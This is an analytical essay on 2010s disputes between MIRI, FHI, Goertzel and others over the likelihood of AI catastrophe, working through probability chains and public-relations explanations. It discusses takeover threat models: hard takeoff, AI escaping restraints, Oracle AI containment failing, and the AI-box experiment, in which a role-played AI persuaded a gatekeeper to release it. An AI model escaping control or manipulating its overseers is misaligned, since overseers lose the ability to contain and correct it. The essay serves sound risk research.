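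| Hard takeoff is fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level, and people will have little hope of stopping it. | Possible, but he couldn't estimate the odds. He thought it very unlikely before an AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and expected fairly gradual progress up to that point. |
| A hard takeoff is very likely to produce an AGI that doesn't respect our right to exist, unless it starts from a provably Friendly design. | He had no strong sense of the probability for an AGI that seemed friendly. Experiments with early systems would show what it depended on. |

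In the LessWrong discussion of the essay, *Ben Goertzel* (2010), several readers criticized Goertzel's response to the first premise. One pointed to human psychopaths as evidence that intelligence doesn't require empathy. Another thought Goertzel had misstated the second premise. This reader thought the main difficulty was building roughly human values into a machine at all, rather than keeping them from drifting afterwards, and that most AGI programmers underestimated this difficulty. Goertzel partly agreed, since he described human values as nebulous, fuzzy and always shifting, and doubted that anyone could turn them into a precise mathematical goal.

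Goertzel accepted that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case, but his main objection was that he had seen no careful argument that it probably would. This is a fair criticism of anyone who claims near-certainty, but it doesn't show that the risk is low, because a person with no strong sense of the probability can't rule out 50%. He favoured going ahead with AGI partly because he expected it to cure diseases and protect people from other technologies, and partly because he didn't believe humanity would voluntarily stop.

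He also doubted that anyone could prove a practical AGI safe, since physicists might revise the laws on which the proof relied. He thought any AGI that ran on realistic computing resources would be unpredictable to some degree. If he was right about this and the Scary Idea is also true, any AGI that people could actually build would probably kill everyone.

Yudkowsky and colleagues hoped to guarantee what an AI was trying to do, which is narrower than guaranteeing what would happen. They gave the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Nobody could prove by inspecting it that it would beat Kasparov, but an inspection might show that it was searching for winning moves and not losing ones. Aliens are not an objection to this narrower guarantee, but Goertzel's point about unpredictable minds still is, because an AI's goals might change in ways that nobody could foresee.

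Goertzel proposed first building simple systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and studying their behavior. People could then use the results to decide whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over humanity. He acknowledged that anyone who accepted the Scary Idea would reject this plan, because one of the early systems might take off. One LessWrong reader drew a comparison with ordinary software, which nearly always has bugs in whatever its makers haven't tested. An AI might repair its own bugs, but only if its bug-fixing worked and its criteria for a bug matched people's.

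Goertzel was much more worried about people misusing early AGIs. He added that such people might hastily create a superhuman AGI that did bad things of its own accord. He considered this different from the Scary Idea, but a reader asked whether it was. If careless people are likely to build such a machine, their carelessness could produce the disaster the institute feared.

Not all of the institute's supporters claimed to be nearly certain of doom. A comment apparently by the bioethicist James Hughes, quoted in the LessWrong discussion, describes the institute's circle as "more or less certain (75% certain)" that AI would lead to annihilation, but this is an outsider's guess. Another reader wrote that certainty would be a mistake, because nobody understood the subject well enough. This reader thought that even a weak belief in the danger justified the same drastic action, because the stakes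 were astronomical.

### Whether Bostrom accepted it

Goertzel also claimed that most other knowledgeable futurists who had close contact with the institute's views did not accept the Scary Idea. He named Robin Hanson, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Bostrom, but cited nothing by any of them.

LessWrong readers asked for a reference showing that Bostrom believed the Scary Idea, that projects like Goertzel's would probably end the human race if nobody had a theory of Friendly AI first. One reader suggested his 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI, which warns about machines with the wrong goals. Another replied that this did not show he believed the idea, since Goertzel urged caution too.

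Bostrom's texts don't show whether he accepted the claim in 2010. By 2012 he had accepted something close to the first premise, writing that it would be easier to create an AI that wanted only to count the grains of sand on a beach than one with human-like values. In *Superintelligence*, he called catastrophe a "plausible default outcome", which is weaker than "highly likely". Goertzel may therefore have been right that Bostrom didn't accept the claim as worded, although Goertzel attributed a very similar view to Bostrom in his 2015 article.

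### The request for a formal argument

Three days after Goertzel's essay, a LessWrong reader asked the institute to publish a concise, mathematical account of why Friendly AI was its top priority. The reader wanted it to include the institute's probabilities, the reasoning behind them, formulas that let other people enter their own values, and a comparison of AI with other existential risks. As a model, the reader pointed to the economists Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok, who had explained why they thought asteroid deflection was important.

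The reader also wanted the institute to consider why we see no sign of runaway AIs elsewhere in the universe. If other civilizations often built machines that spread through space and used up everything they found, we might expect to see the effects. Their absence is some evidence that civilizations don't commonly end this way, but we can infer little from it about our own chances if hardly any civilizations build an AI.

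One commenter thought such a paper wouldn't be useful. Goertzel said his conversations with the institute's supporters almost always came down to the same exchange, which he parodied. A supporter tells Goertzel that his AGI will almost surely kill everyone and, when he asks why, sends him to read LessWrong. When he asks for a formal version of the argument, the supporter replies that it is really complex and that nobody who knows it well has had time to spell it out.

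Another commenter replied with a brief version of the argument. Any AI as smart as a human would improve itself if that helped its goals, and would keep doing so until it was far smarter than all of us. Because this could go wrong in many ways and right in very few, the commenter compared expecting a good result by chance to hitting a golf ball in a random direction from a random place on Earth and hoping for a hole in one. But programmers would be aiming for a good result, so the comparison supports near-certain doom only if aiming hardly helps, which the example doesn't show.

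The commenter blamed cognitive biases for most people's rejection of the argument. Goertzel found that ironic, since Hanson had co-written the blog Overcoming Bias with Yudkowsky and didn't accept the Scary Idea either. Goertzel suggested that emotion might instead have misled the idea's believers, through fear of the unknown or the pleasure of belonging to a group that thinks it understands the world better than everyone else.

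He predicted that a formal analysis would produce a very wide range of probabilities and would support neither the claim that AGI without a provably Friendly design would almost certainly be disastrous nor the claim that it almost certainly wouldn't.

After Yudkowsky gave his 10% in 2011, one reader tried a rough calculation. The reader gave a high probability to each of four claims: people would eventually write a self-improving program with human-level intelligence, it would become too smart for us to predict, it would escape any restraints, and it could then wipe out humanity if it "wanted" to. The reader found it hard to see how anyone could rationally get a total below 12%. That figure assumes that technological civilization lasts long enough, and the reader didn't know how to estimate the chance that humans would destroy themselves first. The calculation covers only whether an AI could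 kill us and omits how likely it is to have goals that would lead it to do so, which was the main point in dispute.

### What the institute published

The institute's formal publications were much more guarded. In the 2010 overview, Yudkowsky and colleagues write that they don't see their job as predicting whether an intelligence explosion will go well or badly, and that there would be no point in trying to change the outcome if it were already fixed. They say many AI designs might look safe at first but "could cause human extinction" if they developed as far as an intelligence explosion. They give no probability, and have little confidence that human-level AI will arrive within a few decades.

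Yudkowsky is the paper's first-named author, so its caution can't be attributed to dissenting colleagues writing without him. The word "could" is consistent with his stronger claims, since something that is 95% likely could happen. But someone who read only this paper would not learn that he saw disaster as nearly unavoidable without Friendly AI.

In a 2012 book chapter, Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, and Anna Salamon, one of its researchers, make a similar argument. They argue that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100 and a "good chance" that vastly superhuman AI would follow. They write that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion "could destroy everything we value", while a controlled one would bring enormous benefits.

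Muehlhauser and Goertzel agreed at the start of *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012) that humanity was on a risky course in general. According to one reader, Goertzel called the claim about controlled and uncontrolled explosions "almost obvious". So he largely accepted the institute's official position that AI could destroy everything, but he disagreed with the people around it who thought this outcome very probable without a proof of safety.

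The institute's website The Uncertain Future also let users enter their own probabilities for questions about the arrival of AI, including how likely a disaster other than nuclear war was to set AI back by decades or centuries. Users could read claims by various authors and start from the designers' interpretation of some of them. The designers' median was 0.5%, apparently per year, for the astronomer Martin Rees, 0.2% for Bostrom, within a range from 0.01% to about 4%, and 0.002% for a writer who had catalogued failed predictions of the end of the world.

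The question was about disasters that would delay AI, so none of these figures measures the danger from AI itself. But the site shows that some people at the institute wanted explicit estimates with wide ranges. Michael Anissimov, who worked on the site, urged futurists to use probabilities instead of "facile absolutes or vague phrases".

### "Probably not doomed"

Between May and September 2013, judging by other comments, a reader asked what justified the claim that MIRI had a "medium" probability of success. The discussion that followed shows how far people inside the institute disagreed about its chances.

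A supporter argued that MIRI and everybody else would almost certainly fail. Yudkowsky argued against this unconditional prediction of near-certain doom. He saw no reason to think that a problem must be nearly impossible just because it was important, and he did not believe that Friendly AI was impossible. But he wouldn't give odds of success, saying that he didn't know how to estimate them and that people could work out the probability after MIRI had succeeded.

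Salamon wrote in the same discussion that Yudkowsky had avoided giving probability estimates in many contexts. He said the question annoyed him because any answer would make him look arrogant. She replied that people choosing among ways to reduce AI risk needed such estimates. Even close colleagues therefore had trouble learning his estimate of the overall chance of catastrophe, if he had one.

Another participant asked whether we were "probably doomed", and Carl Shulman answered that we were probably not doomed by AI, although the risk was significant. Another reader's question to him describes him as a MIRI research fellow at the time. Shulman added that Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, would say the same. He also cited FHI's surveys, in which the typical respondent thought existential catastrophe less likely than a good outcome. Since he gave weight to others' views, his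 answer is closer to an all-things-considered belief than to an independent impression.

"Probably not" means the chance of doom is below 50%, but it could be anywhere from a few percent to almost half. One reader wondered why somebody with Shulman's views worked at MIRI. He replied that its work had reduced the risk and was worth funding even if it was unlikely to be what prevented a catastrophe.

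Shulman gave several reasons for rejecting a very high probability of doom. He argued that people could control an AI that was not yet vastly superhuman, since societies already restrain human criminals, and an AI's designers could also copy it, test it, read its internal states and alter its desires. Such AIs could then help solve the safety problem. He wrote that if 10 to 50 people could solve it in less than fifty years, 100 to 500 AIs running 1,200 times as fast should need less than a month.

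At that speed, each AI does a century of work in a month, so 100 of them do 10,000 years of work, compared with 500 for ten people working for fifty years. The AIs could therefore be much less capable than the people they replace and still do as much, but only if they can do this kind of work at all and people can trust the results.

Wei Dai, a regular LessWrong contributor, challenged both assumptions. He thought Friendly AI depended largely on unsolved philosophical problems, and that early AIs would probably be better at making AI more powerful than at solving them. He also argued that finishing fifty years of work in a month would leave people almost no time to check it. Shulman agreed that the plan was risky and said it would depend on international cooperation and on how long the leading project could stay ahead of its rivals. Dai still considered the plan dangerous, but accepted the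 point as an argument against the view that the world dies unless Yudkowsky's plan succeeds.

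## The 2012 account of why Oxford was less worried

In 2012, the year before he questioned Shulman about the probability of AI catastrophe, Wei Dai asked Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at FHI, how opinions there differed from those at the Singularity Institute. Armstrong's reply is the closest there is to an inside account, with numbers, of what people at FHI thought about AI risk.

The account came in the comments under Muehlhauser's *AI Risk and Opportunity* (2012), a list of open questions about AI strategy that was on LessWrong by 6 March that year. Armstrong posted short answers to the questions, and Dai asked him about his most important disagreements with others at FHI and the Singularity Institute. Armstrong knew both groups, and in April 2011 he had written a paper with Shulman, who was then at the Singularity Institute. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) begin with the argument that AI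 might replace people in almost every field this century, including AI research, and so greatly speed up technological progress.

Armstrong told Dai that he was more worried about AI than his FHI colleagues were, and probably about as worried as people at the Singularity Institute. His colleagues considered AI one of the top risks, and were also looking at nuclear war, synthetic biology, nanotechnology, other pandemics and social collapse. But they didn't accept that AI "inevitably goes foom and inevitably takes over", and their estimates for these events were closer to 50% than 100%.

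Another reader took this to mean that FHI put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and asked what could worry them more. Armstrong explained that his colleagues had estimated a series of conditional statements, such as "AI possible this century", "if AI then FOOM" and "if FOOM then DOOM". They gave these probabilities between 20% and 80%, which he thought multiplied out to 10–20%. He added that his colleagues, unlike him and the Singularity Institute, didn't see AI as the one overwhelming issue, but that he hadn't said other risks worried them more.

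This account is Armstrong's recollection alone. He said he had the figures somewhere but couldn't find them. He didn't say how many colleagues had given estimates or what they meant by "doom". When Dai asked where to read FHI's analysis of AI risk, he didn't name a document. He also had little faith in such numbers. When Muehlhauser asked how hard a takeoff would be, Armstrong wrote that there was little useful data and recommended scenario planning over probability estimates.

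In 2013 Bostrom called the same range "fairly typical", but he was describing existential risks of every kind. If FHI researchers put AI alone at 10–20% and took several other dangers seriously, their estimates of the total risk should have been higher. Both accounts could be right, because Bostrom was reporting the views of a wider group, but Armstrong may also have misremembered.

### Multiplying the steps

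Armstrong's numbers are at least consistent with one another. To get 10–20% from three equally probable steps, each has to be between about 46% and 58%, which fits his remark that the estimates were closer to 50% than to 100%. His list ended with "etc...", so there may have been more steps. With four, each would have to be between about 56% and 67%. His colleagues' range for the steps allows a much wider range of totals, from 0.8% for three steps at 20% each to 51% for three at 80%.

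The probabilities in the table are invented. The last column leaves out the first step and gives the chance of doom if somebody builds AI this century.

| Case | AI this century | Foom, if AI | Doom, if foom | Doom through AI | Doom, if AI is built |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step at 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Every step at 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 21.6% | 36% |
| AI more likely | 80% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 25% |
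| Foom more likely | 50% | 95% | 50% | 24% | 48% |
| Doom more likely | 50% | 50% | 95% | 24% | 48% |
| Foom and doom more likely | 50% | 95% | 95% | 45% | 90% |
| All three more likely | 80% | 95% | 95% | 72% | 90% |

A modest disagreement about each step can look like a deep disagreement about the overall probability. The person in the first row thinks each step is as likely as not, while the person in the last row thinks each one is likely or very likely. Even moving every step from 50% to 60% raises the overall probability by nearly three quarters.

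The step with the lowest probability can change the total most, because it has the most room to rise. Suppose someone gives 80% to AI arriving this century, 50% to foom and 30% to foom leading to doom, for a total of 12%. Becoming certain of the first step would raise the total only to 15%, compared with 24% for the second and 40% for the third. Since Armstrong didn't say which of his colleagues' steps were near 20% and which near 80%, we can't tell what would have changed their minds most. A colleague who shared Hanson's doubts about a sudden local takeoff would have given foom a low probability.

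People inside the Singularity Institute also disagreed about the arrival step. In a LessWrong discussion from around 2013, Shulman put his median date for roughly human-level AI near the end of the century, assuming no catastrophe interrupted progress, and later averaged his recent predictions to get 2083. Yudkowsky called this "enormously optimistic" and was surprised that a close colleague's date was so far from his own. With a median of 2083, Shulman's probability for AI this century must have been above 50%, but perhaps not by much. FHI researchers had their own reasons to avoid extreme answers on this question. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) call predicting AI's development difficult but, for some analysts, vital.

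In April 2012, in the same series of posts, Muehlhauser drew his own probability tree, which divided the future by which transformative event came first. His illustrative numbers were 1% for Friendly AI, 52% for unfriendly AI and 35% for some other doom, with the rest going to brain emulation and other events. In the branches where AI comes first, it is unfriendly 98% of the time. Muehlhauser didn't present these numbers as his forecast, but they fit the pattern we would expect from the Singularity Institute, with real doubt about whether AI would come first and hardly any that it would be unfriendly if nothing else changed.

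### When the steps depend on one another

Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer, even if the steps aren't independent, as long as each probability assumes that everything earlier in the chain has happened. People go wrong when they answer each question separately and forget what they would have learned if the earlier steps had happened.

Suppose intelligence is equally likely to be easy or hard to build and improve. If it is easy, each of the three steps has an 80% chance, and if it is hard, each has a 20% chance. The chance of all three is then 26%, the average of 51.2% in the easy case and 0.8% in the hard case. Somebody who averages the two cases for each step before multiplying will get 50% per step and only 12.5% overall. This is too low because if AI does arrive this century, intelligence is probably easy, so the chance of foom should rise to 68%, and after a foom the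 chance of doom should rise to about 76%.

The error can also go the other way. Steady progress by many competing companies might make AI this century more likely and a sudden takeoff by one of them less likely. Suppose AI has an 80% chance and foom a 20% chance in one world, those two figures are swapped in the other, and doom after foom has a 50% chance in both. Each step again averages 50%, but the true total is 8%. Armstrong's description of the statements as "conditional" suggests that his colleagues tried to take earlier steps into account, but we can't check how well they did.

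The three steps he named also leave out catastrophes that follow a slow takeoff, though his "etc..." may have covered them. If each step has a 50% probability, a 10% chance of doom after a slow takeoff would raise the total from 12.5% to 15%.

Bates, whose best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI was about 1.6%, warns in a later essay, *Dissolving AI Risk*, that averages mislead when the conditional probability of each step is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. The problem is much milder for a range like Armstrong's. If each of three independent steps could equally well be anywhere from 20% to 80%, the average product is 12.5% and the median is about 10.5%.

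Two later estimates show how much results can differ when people use the same chain of steps. AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, a collection of published figures, includes a 2021 model by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith with six steps leading to existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith's probabilities ranged from 40% to 95% and multiplied to about 5%, which he raised to above 10% the next year. Nate Soares, of MIRI, used the same model and got 77%. If all six steps were equally likely, each would need a probability of 61% to produce Carlsmith's original total and about 96% to produce Soares's.

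### If somebody builds AI

The 10–20% estimate allows for the possibility that nobody builds AI this century. Dividing it by the probability that AI arrives gives the chance of doom if AI is built. That chance is 12.5–25% if Armstrong's colleagues put the probability of arrival at 80%, and 20–40% if they put it at 50%. Armstrong said none of the steps was above 80%, so if the chain has three steps, the two that remain after removing arrival give at most a 64% chance of doom.

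These conditional figures are a fairer comparison with what people at the Singularity Institute usually said, since their claims assumed that somebody built the machine. The figures are still well short of near-certainty, so the difference in conditions explains only part of the gap between the two groups.

Toby Ord, another FHI philosopher, later gave both an unconditional and a conditional estimate. AI Impacts lists his 2020 figures as a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120, and a 20% chance that humanity loses its future if something more intelligent than us is created this century.

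Armstrong's 10–20% is two to four times the 5% median from FHI's 2008 survey. Different people gave the two numbers, and the survey covered only extinction, which could explain some of the difference. Even so, if Armstrong remembered correctly, the FHI staff he considered less worried than himself thought catastrophe was more likely than the 5% that people usually quote as Oxford's estimate.

### Selection and anchoring

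Armstrong suspected that he worried more than his colleagues because of anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to one's starting point. He had come to FHI's work through AI risk, while others had come from different angles. He also spent much more time than they did on LessWrong, which made AI risks "very salient".

This explanation combines selection, where people who already worry about AI choose to work on it, with influence, where working on a danger or reading about it every day makes it seem more likely. Selection alone could produce a large gap between two institutes. Suppose the private estimates of a large group of people are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Everyone above 70% joins an institute devoted to AI, and everyone else joins one that studies all kinds of catastrophe. The average estimates at the two institutes will be 85% and 35%, although nobody has changed their mind.

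Some selection is likely, given the history of the two institutes. The Singularity Institute existed to work on AI, while FHI's first big project was on human enhancement. FHI still presented AI as one concern among several in March 2014, when The Next Web (2014) described its work as covering nuclear war, meteor strikes and, perhaps unexpectedly, AI. In the same article, Armstrong complained that academics had published more papers on dung beetles or Star Trek than on existential risks.

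If selection explains the gap, people's estimates should have been far apart before they joined, rather than moving apart afterwards through influence. Nobody seems to have recorded estimates from before and after people joined. Armstrong's case fits either explanation, since he had been drawn to AI risk before he joined FHI and then spent years reading LessWrong.

We can't tell from either mechanism who was right. Someone who has spent years on AI may have an exaggerated fear of it, or may have understood something that a specialist in pandemics has missed. Armstrong recognised this and said he wasn't sure what it meant for accuracy. He was explaining why he differed from colleagues in the same building. The explanation extends naturally to the Singularity Institute, but he didn't apply it there himself.

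### Armstrong's considered opinion

Armstrong couldn't tell whose view was more accurate, so he said his "considered opinion" was that AI was less risky than he individually believed. In the terms used earlier, the risk was lower in his all-things-considered belief than in his independent impression. He gave no number for either.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that his own reasoning led to 60% and his colleagues' to 15%. If he gave both equal weight, he would report about 38%, and the gap between his figure and their 15% would be only half the original disagreement. If his colleagues did the same, they would also report about 38%. The published figures would then show no disagreement, even though each side still found the other's arguments just as unconvincing.

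The same doubt applies to the 10–20%. Armstrong's colleagues knew what people at the Singularity Institute thought and that most AI researchers were much less concerned. They may have adjusted towards one group or the other, or not at all. If they had already moved towards people like Armstrong before he moved towards them, he would have been counting some of his own opinion twice. Michael Aird, who later compiled a database of existential risk estimates, warns that the estimates are unlikely to be very independent, since many of the people who made them had seen one another's figures or talked at length. Aird also found it hard to be sure what some of them were estimating, or under what conditions.

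In 2024, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said he thought the risk was above 50%, but that a figure taking into account the opinions of everyone he knew would be about 10–20%.

Armstrong's later estimates are harder to interpret because it isn't clear whether they were his own impressions or his considered opinions. In May 2014 he discussed humanity's chances of survival in an interview that Danaylov published as *Stuart Armstrong* (2014). AI Impacts lists his estimate from it as a 33–50% chance that humanity would not survive, in the context of artificial superintelligence. For 2020 it lists 5–30% for the chance that AI could threaten humanity's survival or permanently curtail its potential. If the 2014 figure was his own impression, Armstrong gave humanity at least a 50% chance of survival while considering himself about as worried as the Singularity Institute. If it was his considered opinion,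 his own impression of the risk may have been much higher.

### Whether Friendly AI could be ready in time

Armstrong's main disagreement with the Singularity Institute was about what to do. He thought Friendly AI was unlikely to be ready in time, so he wanted to explore alternatives, including an Oracle AI (a system that only answers questions), an AI designed to have little impact on the world, and whole brain emulation.

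Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong contributor, asked why this was a disagreement, and who at the Singularity Institute thought Friendly AI was likely to be ready in time. Armstrong rephrased his point, saying he thought the other methods were less likely to be safe but more likely to be finished, so pursuing them had a higher expected gain. He would expect a design to work if Bostrom and Yudkowsky both agreed that it was a Friendly AI, but he didn't think they were likely to agree on one. He thought they were more likely to agree on how to build a proper Oracle, which might then turn out to be unsafe.

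As an example with invented numbers, suppose researchers have a 2% chance of finishing a Friendly AI design in time, and a finished design has a 95% chance of being safe. The overall chance of success is then 1.9%. If they have a 20% chance of finishing an Oracle in time, and a finished Oracle has only a 30% chance of being safe, the overall chance is 6%.

Dai thought Oracles were dangerous because it seemed much easier to get from an Oracle to an unfriendly AI than to a Friendly AI. Once people knew how to build Oracles, somebody would fail to contain one or would modify it to act on its own. Armstrong replied that he wasn't advocating building Oracles, only pushing projects that would otherwise build an unfriendly AI towards building an Oracle instead. That might give people time to see that superintelligence was possible, take safety seriously, and run experiments, whereas the theory behind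 Friendly AI had to be right the first time. Nesov worried that safety guidelines for Oracles would persuade AI researchers that they had dealt with the problem. In Armstrong's experience, getting them to admit there might be a problem was over 90% of the battle.

Muehlhauser, the institute's director, was open to Armstrong's approach. In *So You Want to Save the World*, he had asked whether researchers should aim for something like Oracle AI, and cited Armstrong's work on it. In the 2012 discussion, he wrote that he wasn't wedded to Friendly AI and wanted to do whatever was best.

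This disagreement also affects how we read the chain of probabilities. The chain had no separate step for whether anybody solved the safety problem, so "if foom then doom" had to include it. An FHI researcher could have put "if foom then doom" at 50% by thinking that, without a solution, a superintelligence was 95% likely to be fatal, and that there was a 47% chance of a solution in time. That researcher would have agreed with Yudkowsky about unsafe AI but been far more hopeful about solving the problem. Another could have reached 50% by doubting that even an unsafe AI would take over. Armstrong's remark that his colleagues didn't think a takeover inevitable suggests the second view, but it doesn't rule out the first.

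Armstrong himself was not hopeful about a solution, and his interest in Oracles depended partly on the speed of takeoff. He thought they would help tremendously in a medium-speed takeoff, because people could use them to experiment. In a slow takeoff, people would have moved beyond Oracles before AI became dangerously intelligent, and a fast one would be dangerous for the usual reasons. Someone as confident of a very fast takeoff as Yudkowsky sometimes sounded would have had much less use for Oracles.

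## Real disagreement or different ways of speaking in public

When Armstrong explained why he worried more than his colleagues did, he assumed that they really believed different things. But people at the two institutes may instead have held similar beliefs and spoken about them differently in public, or they may have been talking about different events.

### What each explanation predicts

Real disagreement would not be surprising, because nobody had built a superintelligence and there was no track record to bring people's estimates closer together. If the groups did disagree, their estimates should still differ in informal conversation and in anonymous answers to the same question.

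The two groups may have sounded further apart than they were because they wrote for different readers. Bostrom wanted academics, officials and journalists to take him seriously, and they tend to stop listening to anyone who predicts the end of the world. Yudkowsky had less to lose because he wrote mostly for enthusiasts on blogs and mailing lists, who were used to strong claims. If two people both put the chance of catastrophe at 60%, one might therefore call it "plausible" and the other "almost certain". If this explanation is right, the two sides should differ less in private, and the same author should sound different in different outlets.

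The statements may also be about different things, since Yudkowsky's strongest claims are conditional, unlike Oxford's 5% estimate. If so, the gap should shrink once we match the conditions and dates, regardless of the audience.

All three explanations could be partly right. Suppose a blogger puts the chance of catastrophe at 95% if somebody builds an unsafe superintelligence, and an academic publishes a figure of 10% by 2100. The academic privately believes the figure is 20%, and thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone builds such a machine by then. The academic's private estimate, if somebody does build one, is therefore 40%. Of the 85-point gap between the two stated figures, caution in public accounts for 10 points, the missing condition for 20, and real disagreement for 55. If we correct for the condition before the caution, the condition accounts for 10 points and caution for 20, but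 the disagreement is still 55.

### Goertzel's case for a difference in manner

Goertzel makes the main argument that Bostrom and Yudkowsky differed mostly in style. His 2015 article traces the big ideas in *Superintelligence* to Yudkowsky. Goertzel had read many of Bostrom's papers and organised a conference with him in Oxford in 2012. He compares Bostrom to the philosopher David Chalmers, who in 2010 rigorously examined arguments about runaway machine intelligence that others had made more casually.

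Goertzel says Yudkowsky writes for young enthusiasts who want to belong to an exclusive club of very bright people, while Bostrom addresses the "sober, buttoned-down grown-up world". Goertzel also says Bostrom's book helped persuade Elon Musk to give $10 million for research on making AI beneficial, and that the two largest grants from this money went to FHI and MIRI.

Goertzel complains that Bostrom is almost impossible to argue with because of his hedges. For example, Bostrom claims that a "broad spectrum" of intelligent agents would pursue the same intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources. Goertzel asks whether that means 90% of them, 10% or 0.01%, and says nobody knows enough to give even a rough number.

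Goertzel concedes that Bostrom never says in *Superintelligence* that powerful AI, built by ordinary science and engineering, would probably kill all humans, but he says "this undertone is clearly there throughout wide swaths of the book". He points to the title of the eighth chapter, "Is the default outcome doom?", and notes that Bostrom wrote no matching chapter on whether the default outcome is utopia. He also objects to a passage on fast takeoff in which people notice nothing unusual before "the game is already lost". Bostrom doesn't mention there that a fast takeoff might turn out wonderfully. Goertzel thinks Bostrom repeatedly moves from "possible" to "quite likely" without much justification.

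### Reading an undertone

Goertzel's position shows why people who share these ideas need not agree on a probability. He attributes six core beliefs to both Bostrom and Yudkowsky. He accepts the first four, including that self-improving machines are a very likely path to superintelligence. He partly accepts the fifth, that such a machine will probably end up with goals far from human values. But he largely rejects the sixth, that this would quite likely end the human race, and he thinks the odds of AI killing everyone are "not that high". Even if Bostrom accepted all six beliefs, he could have been more confident or less confident of each than Yudkowsky was.

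The book's focus on dangers is weak evidence too, because someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 20% would also have good reason to write mostly about how to avoid it. Bostrom himself explained in The Register's *Meet the man who inspired Elon Musk’s fear of the robot uprising* (2015) that extremely good and extremely bad outcomes were both "on the table", and that it made sense to focus on the downsides to see what work people needed to do. He saw a good chance of a "really utopian future" if humanity got its act together.

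Suppose that before reading the book, we think Bostrom is equally likely to have considered doom probable or to have considered it a serious but smaller risk. If 90% of authors with the first view would write a book this gloomy, and 60% of authors with the second would, then reading it should raise our confidence that he thought doom probable from 50% to only 60%.

Goertzel also tends to overstate Bostrom's claims. He quotes Bostrom's point that an international AI project could have very broad support without employing many researchers. In principle, Bostrom writes, all of humanity could sponsor the project through the United Nations and it could still employ a single scientist. Goertzel says Bostrom is "advocating" this, but in the quoted sentence Bostrom only says it is possible. Goertzel may also have overstated Bostrom's view when he summarized him as thinking terrible outcomes "very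 likely".

*Superintelligence* argues only that superintelligence would probably follow human-level AI fairly soon, but The Register's reporter wrote that Bostrom considers it "inevitable" once AI reaches that level. In *Science AMA Series*, a public question-and-answer session on Reddit, Bostrom (2014) complained that the philosopher John Searle had taken him to be convinced that superintelligence was imminent. Bostrom said he was "fairly agnostic" about when it would arrive.

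If Goertzel heard a real undertone, it may have been about a conditional probability. The sentence he couldn't find in the book is about AI built by an "ordinary" process of science and engineering, presumably without a special effort to make the AI safe. Bostrom could have agreed with Yudkowsky about such an AI without thinking catastrophe was nearly certain overall.

Goertzel's method makes it hard to find evidence against his reading. If we take gloomy passages as Bostrom's real view and dismiss cheerful remarks to reporters as public relations, nothing he said in public could show that he was less pessimistic than Yudkowsky. To test the reading, we need statements Bostrom made when he had less reason to be careful.

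### Bostrom outside his books

Bostrom's talk with Oxford transhumanists in October 2011 is one of the better tests, because the audience was friendly, he had no prepared lecture, and *Superintelligence* would not be published for another three years. He spoke more vividly than he did in print. He compared humanity to a baby that shakes everything within reach to see what happens, and said the baby may be in a jungle, where its screams alert the lions, rather than safe in a nursery. When someone asked why anybody should try to build a superintelligence, he said he didn't think we should do it now.

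Bostrom also said that his group worked closely with many people from the Singularity Institute, and he cited an experiment by Yudkowsky to show how hard an AI might be to contain. Yudkowsky played an AI trying to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it, and succeeded in three of five attempts. But Bostrom didn't say that catastrophe was nearly certain, or even probable, and nobody asked him for a number. He was willing to guess at probabilities in that conversation, since he suggested something like a 1 in 10 chance that we live in a computer simulation.

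In 2014 and 2015 his tone varied with the occasion, but he did not keep his alarm private. His most pessimistic reported view, that catastrophe was the likelier outcome as things stood, comes from his published interview with Miles. He sounded much more hopeful in a TED talk quoted by CSER, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, where he calls himself "fairly optimistic that this problem can be solved". This is compatible with his worry in the Miles interview that nobody would solve it in time, but he emphasized a different part of the same view on each occasion.

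Bostrom also said in the Reddit session that it would be bad news if we discovered that superintelligence was physically impossible. Even someone who thought catastrophe likely could have said this, if they thought a good outcome would be good enough. Suppose the only possibilities are a future with safe superintelligence, a future with none, and a catastrophe, and that the first is worth ten times as much as the second and the third is worth nothing. The discovery would then be bad news as long as the chance of catastrophe was below 90%, so someone who put it at 80% could have given the same answer. The answer is hard to reconcile only with near-certainty of catastrophe, and even then someone could give it if they valued a good outcome far more highly than in this example.

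Armstrong's 2012 account helps show whether the disagreement was real because it describes what his colleagues thought, not what they published. If they had privately agreed with the Singularity Institute, he would have had no reason to describe himself as more worried than they were. If he remembered their 10–20% estimates correctly, differences in how the two groups spoke in public are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

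Some people near FHI may have been less worried than they let on. Researchers can hide doubt to avoid contradicting colleagues, just as they can hide alarm to seem respectable. An Oxford academic who had worked with Bostrom told the Financial Times that runaway superintelligence would not make a top ten of existential threats. The newspaper withheld the academic's name because the academic didn't want to criticize Bostrom's work publicly.

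### The 2010 dispute over public relations

In August 2010, people on LessWrong argued about whether the Singularity Institute should tone down what it said. The dispute began with *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), by a mathematics graduate student who called himself Jonah S. in comments on the GiveWell blog. He wanted clever people to think seriously about threats to human survival. Most of the people he had met who knew of Yudkowsky did not find Yudkowsky's claims credible, and he thought this had made them less willing to consider the subject at all.

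Jonah S. argued that an audience judges a cause partly by the people who promote it. If listeners think a speaker is making wild claims to gain status, they come to dislike everything the speaker supports, even if the claims are true. He concluded that Yudkowsky had increased existential risk, and that donors should withhold money until the institute required its staff to be more careful. Shulman, who was then at the institute, agreed that it had done some harm to the cause's reputation but thought its overall effect was positive. Jonah S. had also written to Vassar, the institute's president. He understood Vassar to think that people put off by such remarks were too irrational to be much help, but said he might have misunderstood.

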